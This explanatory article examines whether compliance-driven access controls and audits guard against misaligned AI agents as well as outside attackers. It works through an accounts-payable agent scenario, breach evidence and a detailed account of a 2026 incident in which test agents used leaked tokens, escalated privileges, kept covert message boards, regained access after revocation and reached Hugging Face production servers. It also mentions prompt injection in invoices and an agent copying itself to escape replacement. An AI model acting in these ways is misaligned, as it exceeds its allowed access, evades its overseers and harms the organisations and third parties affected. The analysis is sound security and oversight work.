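# Do compliance-driven access controls address AI misalignment, or only outside attackers?

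## What access controls decide, what auditors check, and what misalignment is

Identity and access management (IAM) consists of the systems and procedures an organization uses to decide who or what can log in to its computers and what each account may do there. Many companies pay an outside examiner to test these controls in an IAM audit, because customers and business partners want evidence that their data is safe. Until recently, the accounts belonged to employees and ordinary programs, but companies now also give accounts to AI agents, which are AI models that act through software tools over many steps. An outsider can steal an agent's password or trick the agent, and organizations have long used access controls against thieves. But an agent can also misuse access its owner meant it to have, with no outsider involved. Whether the audited controls help against such misuse depends on what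 information they use and what auditors check.

### Accounts, credentials and permissions

Computer systems represent people and processes as accounts, which are identifiers such as user names or application IDs. Authentication checks that whoever presents an identity is entitled to it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle payment cards, lists the usual kinds of proof: something the user knows (a password), has (a smart card) or is (a fingerprint). A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as the account.

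Programs use many keys that work for anyone who holds a copy. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that the static keys developers like to give to agents do not prove identity, and that any person or program that gets hold of such a key can use the service behind it.

Once a system has settled who is asking, it has to settle what they may do. This is authorization: deciding whether an authenticated account may take a given action on a given resource. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, phrases the question for agents as whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. Written as a function, it looks like this:

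*decide*(account, action, resource, circumstances) → allow or deny

An access rule might allow a payroll clerk's account to read a salary file. Rules can also depend on circumstances, which are facts about the request that a machine can check, such as the hour, the computer it came from or the sum of money involved. The PCI council's guidance, for instance, suggests limiting a program's account to certain computers and certain hours. Administrators usually write the rules by role, so that all clerks get the same access, or by attributes of the account and the resource. The system should refuse any request that no rule grants, and the PCI standard requires this "deny all" default.

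The access control function does not take the requester's reason for acting as an input. A nurse who opens a patient's record to treat him and a nurse who opens it out of curiosity can send the same request, from the same ward, at the same hour, and the function returns the same answer to both. This limit applies across products because a request does not contain the requester's motive in a form that can be checked.

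Some access controls require a reason, but they check only that the requester has supplied one in the right format, so a false reason can pass. The PCI standard requires a documented business justification before staff use a shared account, and many companies require a ticket number before an engineer touches a live database. A human approver may read the justification and doubt it, which is a real safeguard, but then the approver is judging the motive and the rule only records the decision.

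Since the function ignores motives, its protection depends heavily on how much its rules permit. Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its work requires. The PCI council gives two reasons for it, only one of which concerns attackers. Tight permissions limit the damage if an unauthorized person gets into an account, and they keep users who do not understand an application from changing its settings by accident. Neither an intruder nor a user who makes a mistake can use a permission the account lacks, which is the basis for the argument that ordinary access controls limit harm whatever its cause.

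Permissions tend to pile up as people change jobs and systems change function, so companies run periodic access reviews, in which owners confirm or remove each account's permissions. Companies also apply separation of duties to some sensitive operations, splitting the steps so that no single account can complete them all. For example, one employee enters a payment and another releases it.

### The three audits

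Three standards account for much of the auditing that companies cite as proof of security. They differ in who issues them and how much they prescribe.

SOC 2 is an examination of a service organization, a company that runs systems or handles data for other firms. An accountant carries it out using the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA)'s *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The access criteria form a series called CC6. Under CC6.2, a company registers and authorizes users before it issues credentials, and removes the credentials when the authorization ends. CC6.3 covers permissions, "giving consideration to the concepts of least privilege and segregation of duties". CC6.6 covers threats from outside the system's boundaries. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are optional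 illustrations. A 2022 revision changed the points of focus but not the criteria, as Colby explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (2023).

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for running an information security programme. Annex A of the current edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022), lists controls in a sentence or two each. Controls 5.15 to 5.18 and 8.2 to 8.5 cover access. Control 5.16 reads in full: "The full life cycle of identities shall be managed." A company compares its own controls with the annex and may leave out a listed control if it records why. It can then have an outside body certify that it conforms to the standard.

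PCI DSS, the card-payment standard, is far more specific. It applies to organizations that store, process or transmit card data, or that could affect its security. The card brands and banks decide who must prove compliance. Requirement 7 restricts access by business need, requirement 8 covers identification and login, and requirement 10 covers logging and monitoring.

| Control | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | PCI DSS v4.0.1 |
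|---|---|---|---|
| Login and credentials | CC6.1, CC6.2 | 5.16, 5.17, 8.5 | Requirement 8 |
| Permissions | CC6.3 | 5.15, 5.18, 8.2 to 8.4 | 7.2, 7.3 |
| Separation of duties | CC6.3 | 5.3 | Guidance under 7.2.1 |
| Access reviews | Points of focus under CC6.2 and CC6.3 | 5.18 | 7.2.4, 7.2.5.1 |
| Logs and monitoring | CC7.2 | 8.15, 8.16 | Requirement 10 |

These clauses were written with employees and conventional software in mind, so how an agent is classified can have odd effects. If it works under an employee's account, PCI requires a review at least every six months. If it has its own application account, which is better practice, the company sets the interval based on its own risk analysis.

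An auditor checks whether a control is suitably designed and whether people and systems followed it. A SOC 2 type 1 report gives an opinion on the design, while a type 2 report also gives an opinion on how the controls operated throughout a stated period and describes each test and its result. Internal auditors working under ISO 27001 similarly check whether the company's programme conforms to the requirements and whether the company has put it into effect.

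The PCI standard includes the test procedures that assessors follow. To check the design of the six-monthly access review, the assessor reads the company's policies to see whether they define a review with all the required elements. The assessor then interviews the people responsible and examines the records of past reviews. To check the approval of permissions, the assessor compares user IDs and their assigned privileges with the paperwork to see whether an approval exists, whether someone with the authority gave it, and whether the privileges fit the person's role. If there are too many accounts to check them all, the assessor draws a sample without influence from the company, tries to cover the whole period under assessment, and picks different items from those sampled the year before.

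These tests are sensible, and a company that fails them has a problem, but they check how access was granted. An assessor who finds that the right manager approved the right role for an account knows that the account should have its access, but still knows little about whether the company wanted each thing the account did. A clean result doesn't rule out intruders either, since certified firms also suffer breaches.

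One SOC 2 category, "processing integrity," comes closer to examining conduct. The accountant considers whether systems achieve their purpose without error or unauthorized or inadvertent manipulation, which is close to asking whether an agent does its job properly. But the category is optional and separate from the access criteria, and the AICPA notes that examiners usually address it only at the level of a system or function.

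### Misalignment, and how it differs from hijacking

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers typically build an agent. A language model acting as planner breaks the user's task into steps, and the same model or another one carries out each step by calling a tool. Some tools fetch information, while others write files, send emails or run commands. A tool call reaches a protected system as a request under an account, either the agent's own or its user's. The authorization function therefore applies to agents without modification.

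A conventional program sends the requests its programmer provided for, but an agent composes requests as it runs, based on its instructions, the material it has read and any tendencies it acquired in training. So when an organization approves an agent's account, it knows less about what the account will do than when it approves a payroll program's account.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses methods that the people it works for do not want, without an attacker causing it to do so. Misalignment covers at least three situations that call for different remedies.

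In one form of misalignment, the agent has aims that nobody assigned and that arose as a by-product of training. For example, it might secretly copy itself to an outside server to escape a planned replacement. This form most worries researchers who study loss of control, and it is the one in which the agent has a reason to hide what it does.

In another form of misalignment, the agent pursues the aim it was given by harmful means. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this behavior closely, though they do not use the word misalignment. Agents work from broad instructions and may try several paths to a goal, and with generous access they may delete a whole dataset or codebase on the way. Fisher and Galluzzo write that even under strict limits, an agent may gain more privileges by exploiting a vulnerability or using an orphaned credential (one left active after its proper use has ended). Such an agent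 has no aim of its own and treats a refusal from the access system as an obstacle to finishing its task.

An agent can also make a plain error, such as misreading a number or confusing a test system with the live one. Calling this misalignment stretches the word, and some researchers would exclude it. There is a practical reason to include it, though, because a mistaken request can be identical to a deliberate one, and an investigator who has only the request may be unable to tell which it was.

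Hijacking differs from all of these because it requires an outsider who steers the agent. For instance, someone plants an instruction in a web page or document, and the agent retrieves the text while working and obeys the instruction as if its user had written it. The survey by Kim and colleagues covers 128 papers and sorts the attacks under three threat models, each with an adversary who can control outside material that the agent reads, feed text directly into its input, or access its internals. That scope is reasonable for a survey of attacks, but a company could defend against every attack in the taxonomy and still have a misaligned agent.

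A rough test for telling misalignment from hijacking is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing without the outsider. The test gives a clear answer even for a poisoned model, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger. This is hijacking because the agent would not have its aims without the attacker, even though they seem to be its own.

### Whose credential, and whose purpose

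Most cases can be sorted by whether the user obtained the credential rightfully and whether the act serves the organization's purpose. An outside attacker has no rightful access and must steal a credential or exploit a flaw, while an insider uses rightful access against the organization's wishes.

| | The act serves the organization's purpose | The act serves another purpose, or none |
|---|---|---|
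| **Rightful credential** | Ordinary work | Insider; hijacked agent; misaligned agent |
| **Stolen or borrowed credential** | Misaligned agent that uses a key it was not given to finish its assigned task | Outside attacker; misaligned agent that takes a key for some other end |

The table sorts acts rather than actors, so the misaligned agent appears three times. If an agent deletes a dataset to free up space for its task, the act belongs on the right, because the company asked for the task but not the deletion. If the agent restarts a server that needed restarting, but uses an administrator's key it found in a file, the problem is the credential and not the restart. People do the same when they borrow a colleague's password to meet a deadline.

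Authentication distinguishes between the rows of the table. It can expose a stolen credential, but it can't flag anyone in the top row, which includes the hijacked agent, the typical misaligned agent and the dishonest employee. The standards do address the dishonest employee. The AICPA's monitoring guidance under CC7.2 lists "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel" separately from the use of compromised credentials, which is nearly the distinction between the two right-hand cells. But "unauthorized" is ambiguous. It can mean that the access system would refuse the action, or that management would object if it knew. Software can enforce the first, narrower meaning, but misalignment mostly involves actions that are unauthorized in the broader sense.

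### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, emails suppliers when something is unclear, and makes about 2,000 payments a month, each of up to $10,000. It has its own account, and a manager approved its permissions, which match its job. An auditor would find nothing wrong. At that pace, the agent could pay out up to $20 million a month, or $120 million between six-monthly access reviews.

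Suppose a $9,400 payment goes out that the company would not have wanted. A thief may have copied the agent's access token and sent the request. A fraudster may have hidden text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details. The agent may have bought computing time for a project of its own. It may have been told to minimize late payments and settled a disputed bill because that was the quickest way to clear it. Or it may have misread $940.0 as $9,400.

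The hidden line of text resembles a scenario in 2026 guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. According to the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance describes compromised agents approving payments while their actions look legitimate in the audit logs. Those agents had excessive permissions, whereas paying $9,400 is within the accounts-payable agent's job. The authorization function allows all five requests because each is a payment by an account with a $10,000 limit. A rule that also checked which machine the request came from might stop the thief, but it would allow the other four requests.

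## How often certified organizations are breached, and why

No public register lists every security breach or records which of the breached organizations were certified at the time. Researchers therefore cannot compare the breach rate of certified companies with that of similar uncertified ones. They have one certifier's yearly count, a national survey of companies' security controls, some close readings of the standards, and a number of breaches at companies that had recently passed an audit.

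Audits that fail to keep thieves out may also fail to catch an AI agent that misuses its own access. But these are different kinds of failure, and whether the first is evidence of the second depends on why the certified companies were breached.

### Evidence that certificates and controls help

HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) gives the most favorable number, stating that 99.62% of the environments HITRUST had certified reported no breach in 2025, up from 99.36% in 2022. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, which may be a small part of a company. HITRUST is a certification company that started in healthcare in 2007 and writes its own requirements, drawing on ISO 27001, the SOC 2 criteria and other sources. Its contracts require customers to report breaches, outside assessors ask about breaches halfway through its two-year certificate, and its staff watch public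 sources for them.

HITRUST compares its figure of 0.38% with four surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach, and concludes that certification materially reduces the risk. The comparison is poor because the surveys cover whole companies, which have many more places to attack than one certified environment. The British survey's 43% also includes attacks as well as breaches. Companies have less reason to hide a breach from a pollster than from the body that issued their certificate, and those that pay for a demanding certificate probably took security seriously beforehand. HITRUST also has an interest in the comparison because it sells the certificate. The gap is wide enough that some of it is probably real, but these numbers don't show how much of it the certificate caused.

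Two other HITRUST figures are easy to misread. The 0.56% breach rate that HITRUST reports for certified environments "over the prior four years" is the average of the four yearly rates. An environment that stayed certified throughout, with the average risk each year, would have had about a 2.2% chance of a breach. HITRUST also found that none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches on the US government's 2025 list occurred in an environment it had certified. The significance of this depends on how many healthcare organizations hold the certificate. If one in fifty did, and the certificate had no effect, the chance of finding none among the 50 would still be better than one in three.

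An older argument for compliance comes from Verizon, whose forensic team investigates thefts of card data. Verizon reported in the 2010s that none of the breached companies it had studied was fully compliant with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. This is better evidence that controls lapse between audits than that compliant companies are safe, because full compliance is rare on any given day. The edition of the standard in force in 2016 contained 851 controls. A company that met each one 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them at once about 1.4% of the time. Investigators will therefore nearly always find a lapse at a breached company, and they would also find one at most companies that had no breach.

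*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, uses better data. Israel's statistics bureau surveyed 2,500 companies in 2020 and 2021, and 81% replied because answering was compulsory. The researchers analyzed the 993 companies that knew of a 2017 government directive on cyber defense. On average, these companies used 15 of the 20 security controls listed, and 46% had dealt with an attack in the previous year.

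A simple regression on these data gives an odd result, in which each additional control goes with a 2.3-point higher chance of an incident. The reason is that companies often buy security after an attack, and that attractive targets buy more of it. To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many controls a company has but is otherwise unconnected with whether it is attacked. They chose whether the company had fully implemented the 2017 directive. After adjustment for size, industry and other traits, companies that had done so used 1.24 more controls, and the published estimates imply that their chance of an incident was about 5.8 points lower. The method divides one difference by the other:

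*effect of one more control* = −5.8 points ÷ 1.24 controls ≈ −4.7 points

The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.09), though it passes a one-sided test. The researchers also estimated the combined effect of six basic controls, including two-factor authentication and a strong password policy. They predict that having all six lowers the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for large companies with high revenue, online sales and cloud services.

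This calculation assumes that the controls caused the whole 5.8-point difference. Gandal and colleagues interpret implementing the directive as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant company may also hire better engineers or react faster to a warning without adding any of the six controls. Any error in the 5.8 grows more than sixfold in the fall from 80% to 42%, because that fall comes from dividing the 5.8 points by a 15-point difference in how many companies had all six controls. Some companies may also have implemented the directive because of an attack, which the researchers argue would make their estimate too small.

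The survey counted failed attempts as incidents, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported harm. It also counted controls rather than certificates. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. So there is fair evidence that ordinary controls make trouble from outsiders less likely, and much weaker evidence that a certificate does.

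### What full compliance leaves open

A company can comply fully with a standard and still have security gaps that the standard doesn't cover. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues read three American standards line by line, assuming perfect compliance, and found 148 security concerns: 81 in the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, 46 in PCI DSS and 21 in a standard for the electric grid.

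They then asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of the concerns. The experts confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Confirming a concern meant that the expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. These results don't carry over to all 148 concerns, because the researchers deliberately favored high-risk ones when choosing the 49. Of the 36 confirmed concerns, 35 were about the tax and card rules. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine and said that other documents in the same framework helped to protect the systems. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which supports the researchers' decision to read them that way.

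Some of the concerns are directly about access. The tax rules limited people's access to what they needed to know but set no similar limit for machines and systems that needed the data. The researchers rated this gap a low risk, and the experts, who worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, thought it plausible at other organizations. The gap matters more once a company gives a program a clerk's work. The grid standard called for companies to identify who used shared accounts but still allowed such accounts, so an investigator might be unable to tie a harmful action to one person.

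Stevens and colleagues studied flaws in the text of the standards and did not measure how often those flaws led to breaches. They read editions from 2014 and 2016, and the standards have changed since. They do show that an organization can comply with a standard and still be insecure, even when everyone is honest and diligent.

Security staff mostly seem to know that compliance is not enough. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues surveyed 40 security professionals from essential services in the United States for *Above and Beyond*. Only 10 thought compliance programs were enough even for baseline security, and 37 said their organizations did more than they believed the rules required. Common additions included multi-factor authentication and periodic reviews of account access, and organizations often added measures because they had just had an incident. The proportions are rough because the sample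 was small and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts.

### Four causes

A breach at a certified organization has four broad possible explanations: the audit was false, the control lapsed after the auditor saw it, the weak point was outside the audit's scope, or the control worked as intended but was not enough. More than one can apply to the same breach, and outsiders often lack the facts to tell which did.

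#### False audits

The best-known recent allegation of false audits concerns Delve, a startup founded in 2023 that sells software for passing security audits. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who worked for one of Delve's customers, accused it of faking compliance. Drawing on a leaked spreadsheet of clients' audit reports, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. According to the writer, Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiation and included ISO 27001. The writer also said that the software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, and that the customer could publish a web page listing a full set of security measures before implementing any of them.

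According to Development Corporate, DeepDelver found identical boilerplate, including grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports. The percentage appears to represent 493 of the 494 reports. Analytics Drift makes the much stronger claim that the reports were 99.8% identical. Auditors reuse templates, so shared wording alone proves little. Identical findings would be more worrying, and ComplianceHub.Wiki repeats an allegation that 259 reports contained identical conclusions that the auditor had been unable to test something.

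Delve denied the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said on March 20 that it does not conduct audits and that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and four days later it offered customers free re-audits. According to a timeline by Infinity Compliance, a Delve cofounder called the claims falsified, the company compared its role to that of tax preparation software, and in April it said a malicious actor posing as a customer had breached its systems.

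Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, asked it to leave, and Hills reported that the accelerator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. Analytics Drift knew of no formal regulatory action as of April 4. A class action followed, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Y Combinator's decision and the lawsuit do not establish that the reports were false, and Corporate Compliance Insights stressed that the allegations were unproven.

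Accountants have taken the general risk seriously, whatever the truth about Delve. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new AICPA guidance on SOC 2 risks for the accountants who check other firms' audit work. KPMG (2026) warns that an auditor may lose its independence when it has a business relationship with the company that sells its client's compliance software. The auditor then has a reason to keep that company happy.

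#### Lapsed controls

Even an honest audit report has limits. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown says that a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a limited period and was never meant to guarantee security. Companies also know when the auditor is coming. A card-industry assessor told Stevens and colleagues that organizations often delay repairs, and typically assign one or two people full time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection to finish them just in time.

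The retailer Target is a common example of how a recently certified company can still be breached. Auditors certified it as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a massive data breach that November. The timing doesn't show whether Target had fallen out of compliance by then or attackers had found a way around controls that were still working.

The case of Equifax is clearer. The credit bureau held an ISO 27001 certificate when attackers obtained the personal data of more than 147 million people in 2017. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev note in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* that the standard required companies to watch for newly discovered vulnerabilities and act on them, yet Equifax employees had failed to patch a known flaw. The certificate may have made matters worse, since some subsidiaries relied on it and neglected their own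 security reviews. Because the failure was in patching, the case is poor evidence about access controls.

Danylak and colleagues also ran an experiment on why employees neglect certified practices. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud provider where a colleague shares a password to save the company time and money. Participants who perceived a greater security threat felt more fear, which made them more inclined to follow the rules. But those who perceived a greater threat of losing customers were less inclined to follow them, which surprised the researchers. The study measured intentions in an imagined workplace. If the effect holds in real ones, a company that presents its certificate to staff mainly as a sales requirement may make them less likely to follow the practices it certifies.

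#### Weak points outside the scope

A company can also protect everything the auditor examines and still be open to attack through systems the audit doesn't cover. Stevens and colleagues found that the 2016 edition of PCI DSS applied its safeguards only to the part of the network that held card data. Read literally, it let a company pass with no security anywhere else, even though an intruder in a neighboring system might be able to reach the card data. The researchers thought such an attack would be rare but would do critical damage. The standard's drafters told them that version 4 had already addressed this problem.

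Scope may also explain a 2026 breach at Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform for schools and universities. In September 2025, the hacking group ShinyHunters targeted the company's Salesforce systems by deceiving people, according to Bitdefender's *ShinyHunters Breach Instructure Canvas LMS* (2026). On December 9, Instructure (2025) announced that it had renewed its ISO 27001 certificate, SOC 2 type 2 report and PCI DSS attestation. Less than five months later, ShinyHunters got into Canvas itself.

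Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that attackers exploited a flaw involving support tickets in Free for Teacher, the company's free version of Canvas. The data involved included usernames, email addresses, enrollment information and messages. Federal Student Aid's *Ongoing Cybersecurity Incident Involving Canvas Learning Management System* (2026) also identifies the free teacher accounts as the entry point.

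Instructure did not say in its update whether the audits had covered Free for Teacher. If they had not, the attacker entered a certified company through a service the auditors had not examined. If they had, the breach belongs under the next heading, because the attacker worked from a free Instructure account and got further through a software flaw rather than a missing login check.

#### Controls that worked and were not enough

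The grid standard that Stevens and colleagues examined required companies to keep 90 days of logs. Intruders can stay in a network unnoticed for years, so a company could keep every required log and still have no record of how an intruder got in. This was the only grid concern the expert confirmed outright. He explained that the rule reflected how little most grid equipment can store.

Attackers returned to Canvas on May 7, 2026, through a second flaw. According to Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026), monitoring added after the first attack helped the company detect and stop them after about 10 minutes, and they took no more data. This compares only two attacks, but it suggests that the earlier monitoring was too weak and that better monitoring made a difference. It also shows a company adding security after an attack, a habit that makes simple statistics on controls misleading.

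The malware found in LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign a cause to a breach. LiteLLM is software that connects other programs to AI models. Two versions contained code that stole cloud credentials and server keys, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). TechInformed notes that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification, that Delve had reportedly handled the earlier certification work, and that LiteLLM then announced it would seek certification again. These reports don't establish that a thorough audit would have kept the malicious code out. Good access controls at the companies that installed the software would not necessarily have protected them either, because a program they trusted could steal even correctly issued keys.

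### From breaches to misaligned agents

The breach rate among certified companies could rise or fall a great deal without changing what access controls do about an AI agent. Even if no certified company had ever been breached, the accounts-payable agent could still have made its unwanted $9,400 payment. If certified companies were breached every week through unpatched software, that would be alarming, but it would not show whether a second approver would have stopped the payment.

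Breaches by outsiders show that audits can fail at what they are designed to do. The claim about misalignment is that they are designed to do the wrong thing, or only part of the right one. Someone could accept either claim without the other, since an auditor can check every approval correctly without ever checking how the approved access is used.

The same gap weakens the optimistic evidence. The Israeli survey told companies to leave out accidents and report only incidents involving a malicious actor. A company whose agent deleted a database while trying to free up space would have had nothing to report, so Gandal and colleagues could not have detected the benefit of a permission restriction that prevented the deletion. HITRUST judges its requirements by how many known attacker techniques they address. Formal approval of privileges covers 37.5% of the techniques and periodic account reviews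 cover 30.6%, and HITRUST counts four access controls among the five most useful requirements in its entry-level certificate. These scores are a good reason to use access controls against attackers, but because they count only attacker techniques, they don't show how much the controls do about an agent with no adversary behind it.

Least privilege can limit a misaligned agent only if a company has applied it, and the breaches give reason to doubt that certified companies always have. Some of the four causes matter more to this doubt than others.

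| Cause of the breach | Repair | What the repair does about a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| False audit | An independent examiner tests the controls | Exposes agent permissions that nobody had really checked |
| Lapsed control | The company keeps the control running between audits | Removes surplus permissions and old keys that the agent could use |
| Weak point out of scope | The company extends the audit to the neglected systems | Brings agents on those systems under the same limits |
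| Control not enough | The company strengthens the control | Varies: longer logs help to reconstruct what an agent did, while better malware detection probably does little |

These repairs are worth making to guard against misaligned agents as well as thieves. A company that has let its access reviews lapse may have an agent with permission to pay $100,000 when its job requires only $10,000. Catching up on the reviews would cut the possible loss from one payment by nine tenths, but it would not stop the $9,400 payment, which is under the $10,000 the job requires.

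The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily a company finds out about them. Outsiders who want a ransom have to announce themselves. The group that attacked Canvas altered the pages that some students and teachers saw when they logged in, and Instructure eventually negotiated with it for the return of the data. Many of the professionals in the 2022 survey by Stevens and colleagues reported that companies add controls after such incidents. But when an agent pays the wrong invoice, the company may never find out, and so never be prompted to add a control, unless a supplier complains or an employee happens to check the payment.

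## Credentials: stopping thieves, and agents that use keys they were not given

Credential controls address one of the five explanations for the accounts-payable agent's $9,400 payment, that a thief copied its access token. They do this well. Multi-factor login, short-lived tokens, key rotation and tokens bound to their holder work at different points, but all make a copied credential less useful to anyone except its owner.

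### How each control defeats a thief

Multi-factor login helps protect accounts when passwords are stolen. After the user enters a password, the service requires a second, different kind of proof, often a six-digit code from a phone app. The phone and the service have shared a secret number since the user set up the app. Each calculates the code from that secret and the current time, so the code changes about every 30 seconds. A thief who has only the password can't calculate the code. He can guess it, but each guess has roughly a one-in-a-million chance, and most services lock the account after a few failures.

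A thief can still trick the user into typing both the password and the code into a fake login page, then enter them on the real site before the code expires. Passkeys prevent this. The user's device signs a random number from the service, using a private key that never leaves the device. The browser ties the signature to the site's address, so a signature from the fake page does not work on the real one.

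Programs, including AI agents, have no phone to check, so multi-factor login mainly protects people's accounts. A program typically presents a key and receives a token, a temporary credential that it attaches to each later request. People's browsers receive tokens too, once their owners have logged in. Anyone who copies a token can skip the login, second factor included, so its lifetime matters. A thief who copies a token at a random moment has, on average, half of its life left:

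*thief's average time* = token lifetime ÷ 2

A thief who steals a credential halfway through its life can use a one-hour token for 30 minutes, or a one-year key for six months. Half an hour is still enough to do a lot of damage, and a thief who also copies the longer-lived key that renews the tokens can keep getting new ones.

Rotation deals with that longer-lived key. The company creates a new key, installs it in the program that needs it and disables the old one, so every copy of the old key stops working, including copies nobody knew about. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), a summary of Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak within 95 days before the attack. For the other half the gap was longer, so replacing keys every 90 days would have disabled the leaked ones before the attack. That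 would have helped only if the attackers used the leaked credentials, which the figure does not show.

Binding a token to its holder makes a stolen copy useless from the start. The token identifies the holder's private key, and the service accepts a request only with a fresh signature from that key. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot produce the signature, and would have to take over the holder's machine and send requests from there.

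Thieves use credentials often enough to justify this effort. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 study, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. But stolen credentials are no longer the most common way in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of credentials for the first time in 19 years. Descope, which sells login software, reports that 13% began with credential abuse, down from 22% a year earlier. Part of that fall comes from a change in how Verizon sorts cases, and the old method would have given 16%.

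The charts that Descope reproduces also show that the 39% excludes breaches Verizon classes as error or misuse. Misuse is Verizon's term for people abusing access they rightfully hold. The figure therefore fairly measures the problem that credential controls address, but it omits the cases that most resemble a misaligned agent.

Descope reports that Verizon found 37% of organizations had an administrator account without multi-factor login on rented cloud infrastructure. Only 23% of outside suppliers with missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts fixed the problem completely.

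### An agent that logs in as itself

Suppose the company protects its accounts-payable agent with every credential control that works for software. The agent's private key is stored in a chip that does not release it, its tokens last 15 minutes and work only with that key, and the company replaces the key every month. A thief who copies a token can no longer use it to send the $9,400 payment.

The checks don't stop an agent from buying computing time for a project of its own, because each one tests whether the request comes from the agent, and it does. An agent that renewed its token four times an hour would prove its identity about 2,900 times a month, but none of those proofs would show whether the company wanted the payment. The same is true of the disputed bill and the misread invoice.

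Credential controls let the company cut off an agent's access, whatever its motive, by disabling its credential. Short-lived tokens make this faster, because some services keep accepting a token until it expires. Giving each agent its own credential lets the company stop one without stopping the others. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the credential check will not detect it.

Misaligned agents, like outside thieves, can use credentials that belong to someone else, and several did in 2026.

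### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test without the filters its products use to block dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do. It placed the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers it meant to keep off the open internet.

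The trouble started earlier, in training, when OpenAI gave agents a shared credential for Artifactory, an internal package store, so they could get the software packages they needed. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents did this with the valid credential OpenAI had issued them, without exploiting any vulnerability, so authentication worked as it should. But OpenAI had not intended the store as a place for agents to talk to each other.

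Agents also began to use credentials that nobody had issued to them. On May 13 an agent with permitted internet access used a Hugging Face user's token, which was already public, to search for a missing file. On May 26 agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team noticed activity on the message board and some forbidden internet access.

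On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run used the shared credential and a software flaw to get administrator credentials for the package store, and created their own administrator accounts. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

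Agent activity caused an outage in the store on July 4, and investigators then found the administrator accounts. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new research work. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, even though the credentials had been revoked, agents had regained internet access and started a new message board in the rebuilt store, which they could now write to without logging in.

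It is hard to say how much harm the June 27 decision caused. Agents reached Hugging Face's production systems two weeks later, during tests that OpenAI had started after rebuilding the store, so stopping one run in June might not have prevented it. Still, the June responders had seen the message board, while the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about it, according to OpenAI. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert also came from monitoring the network, after the store had been accepting the agents' notes for more than six weeks.

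#### From exposed tokens to production systems

On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access to the platform, and posted them on the message board. Over the next three days agents used exposed credentials, together with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to get into its production systems. There they took more credentials, including keys to the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Some limits worked, including Hugging Face permissions that blocked one agent from reading more secrets with a server's temporary credentials.

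In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four services other than Hugging Face. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

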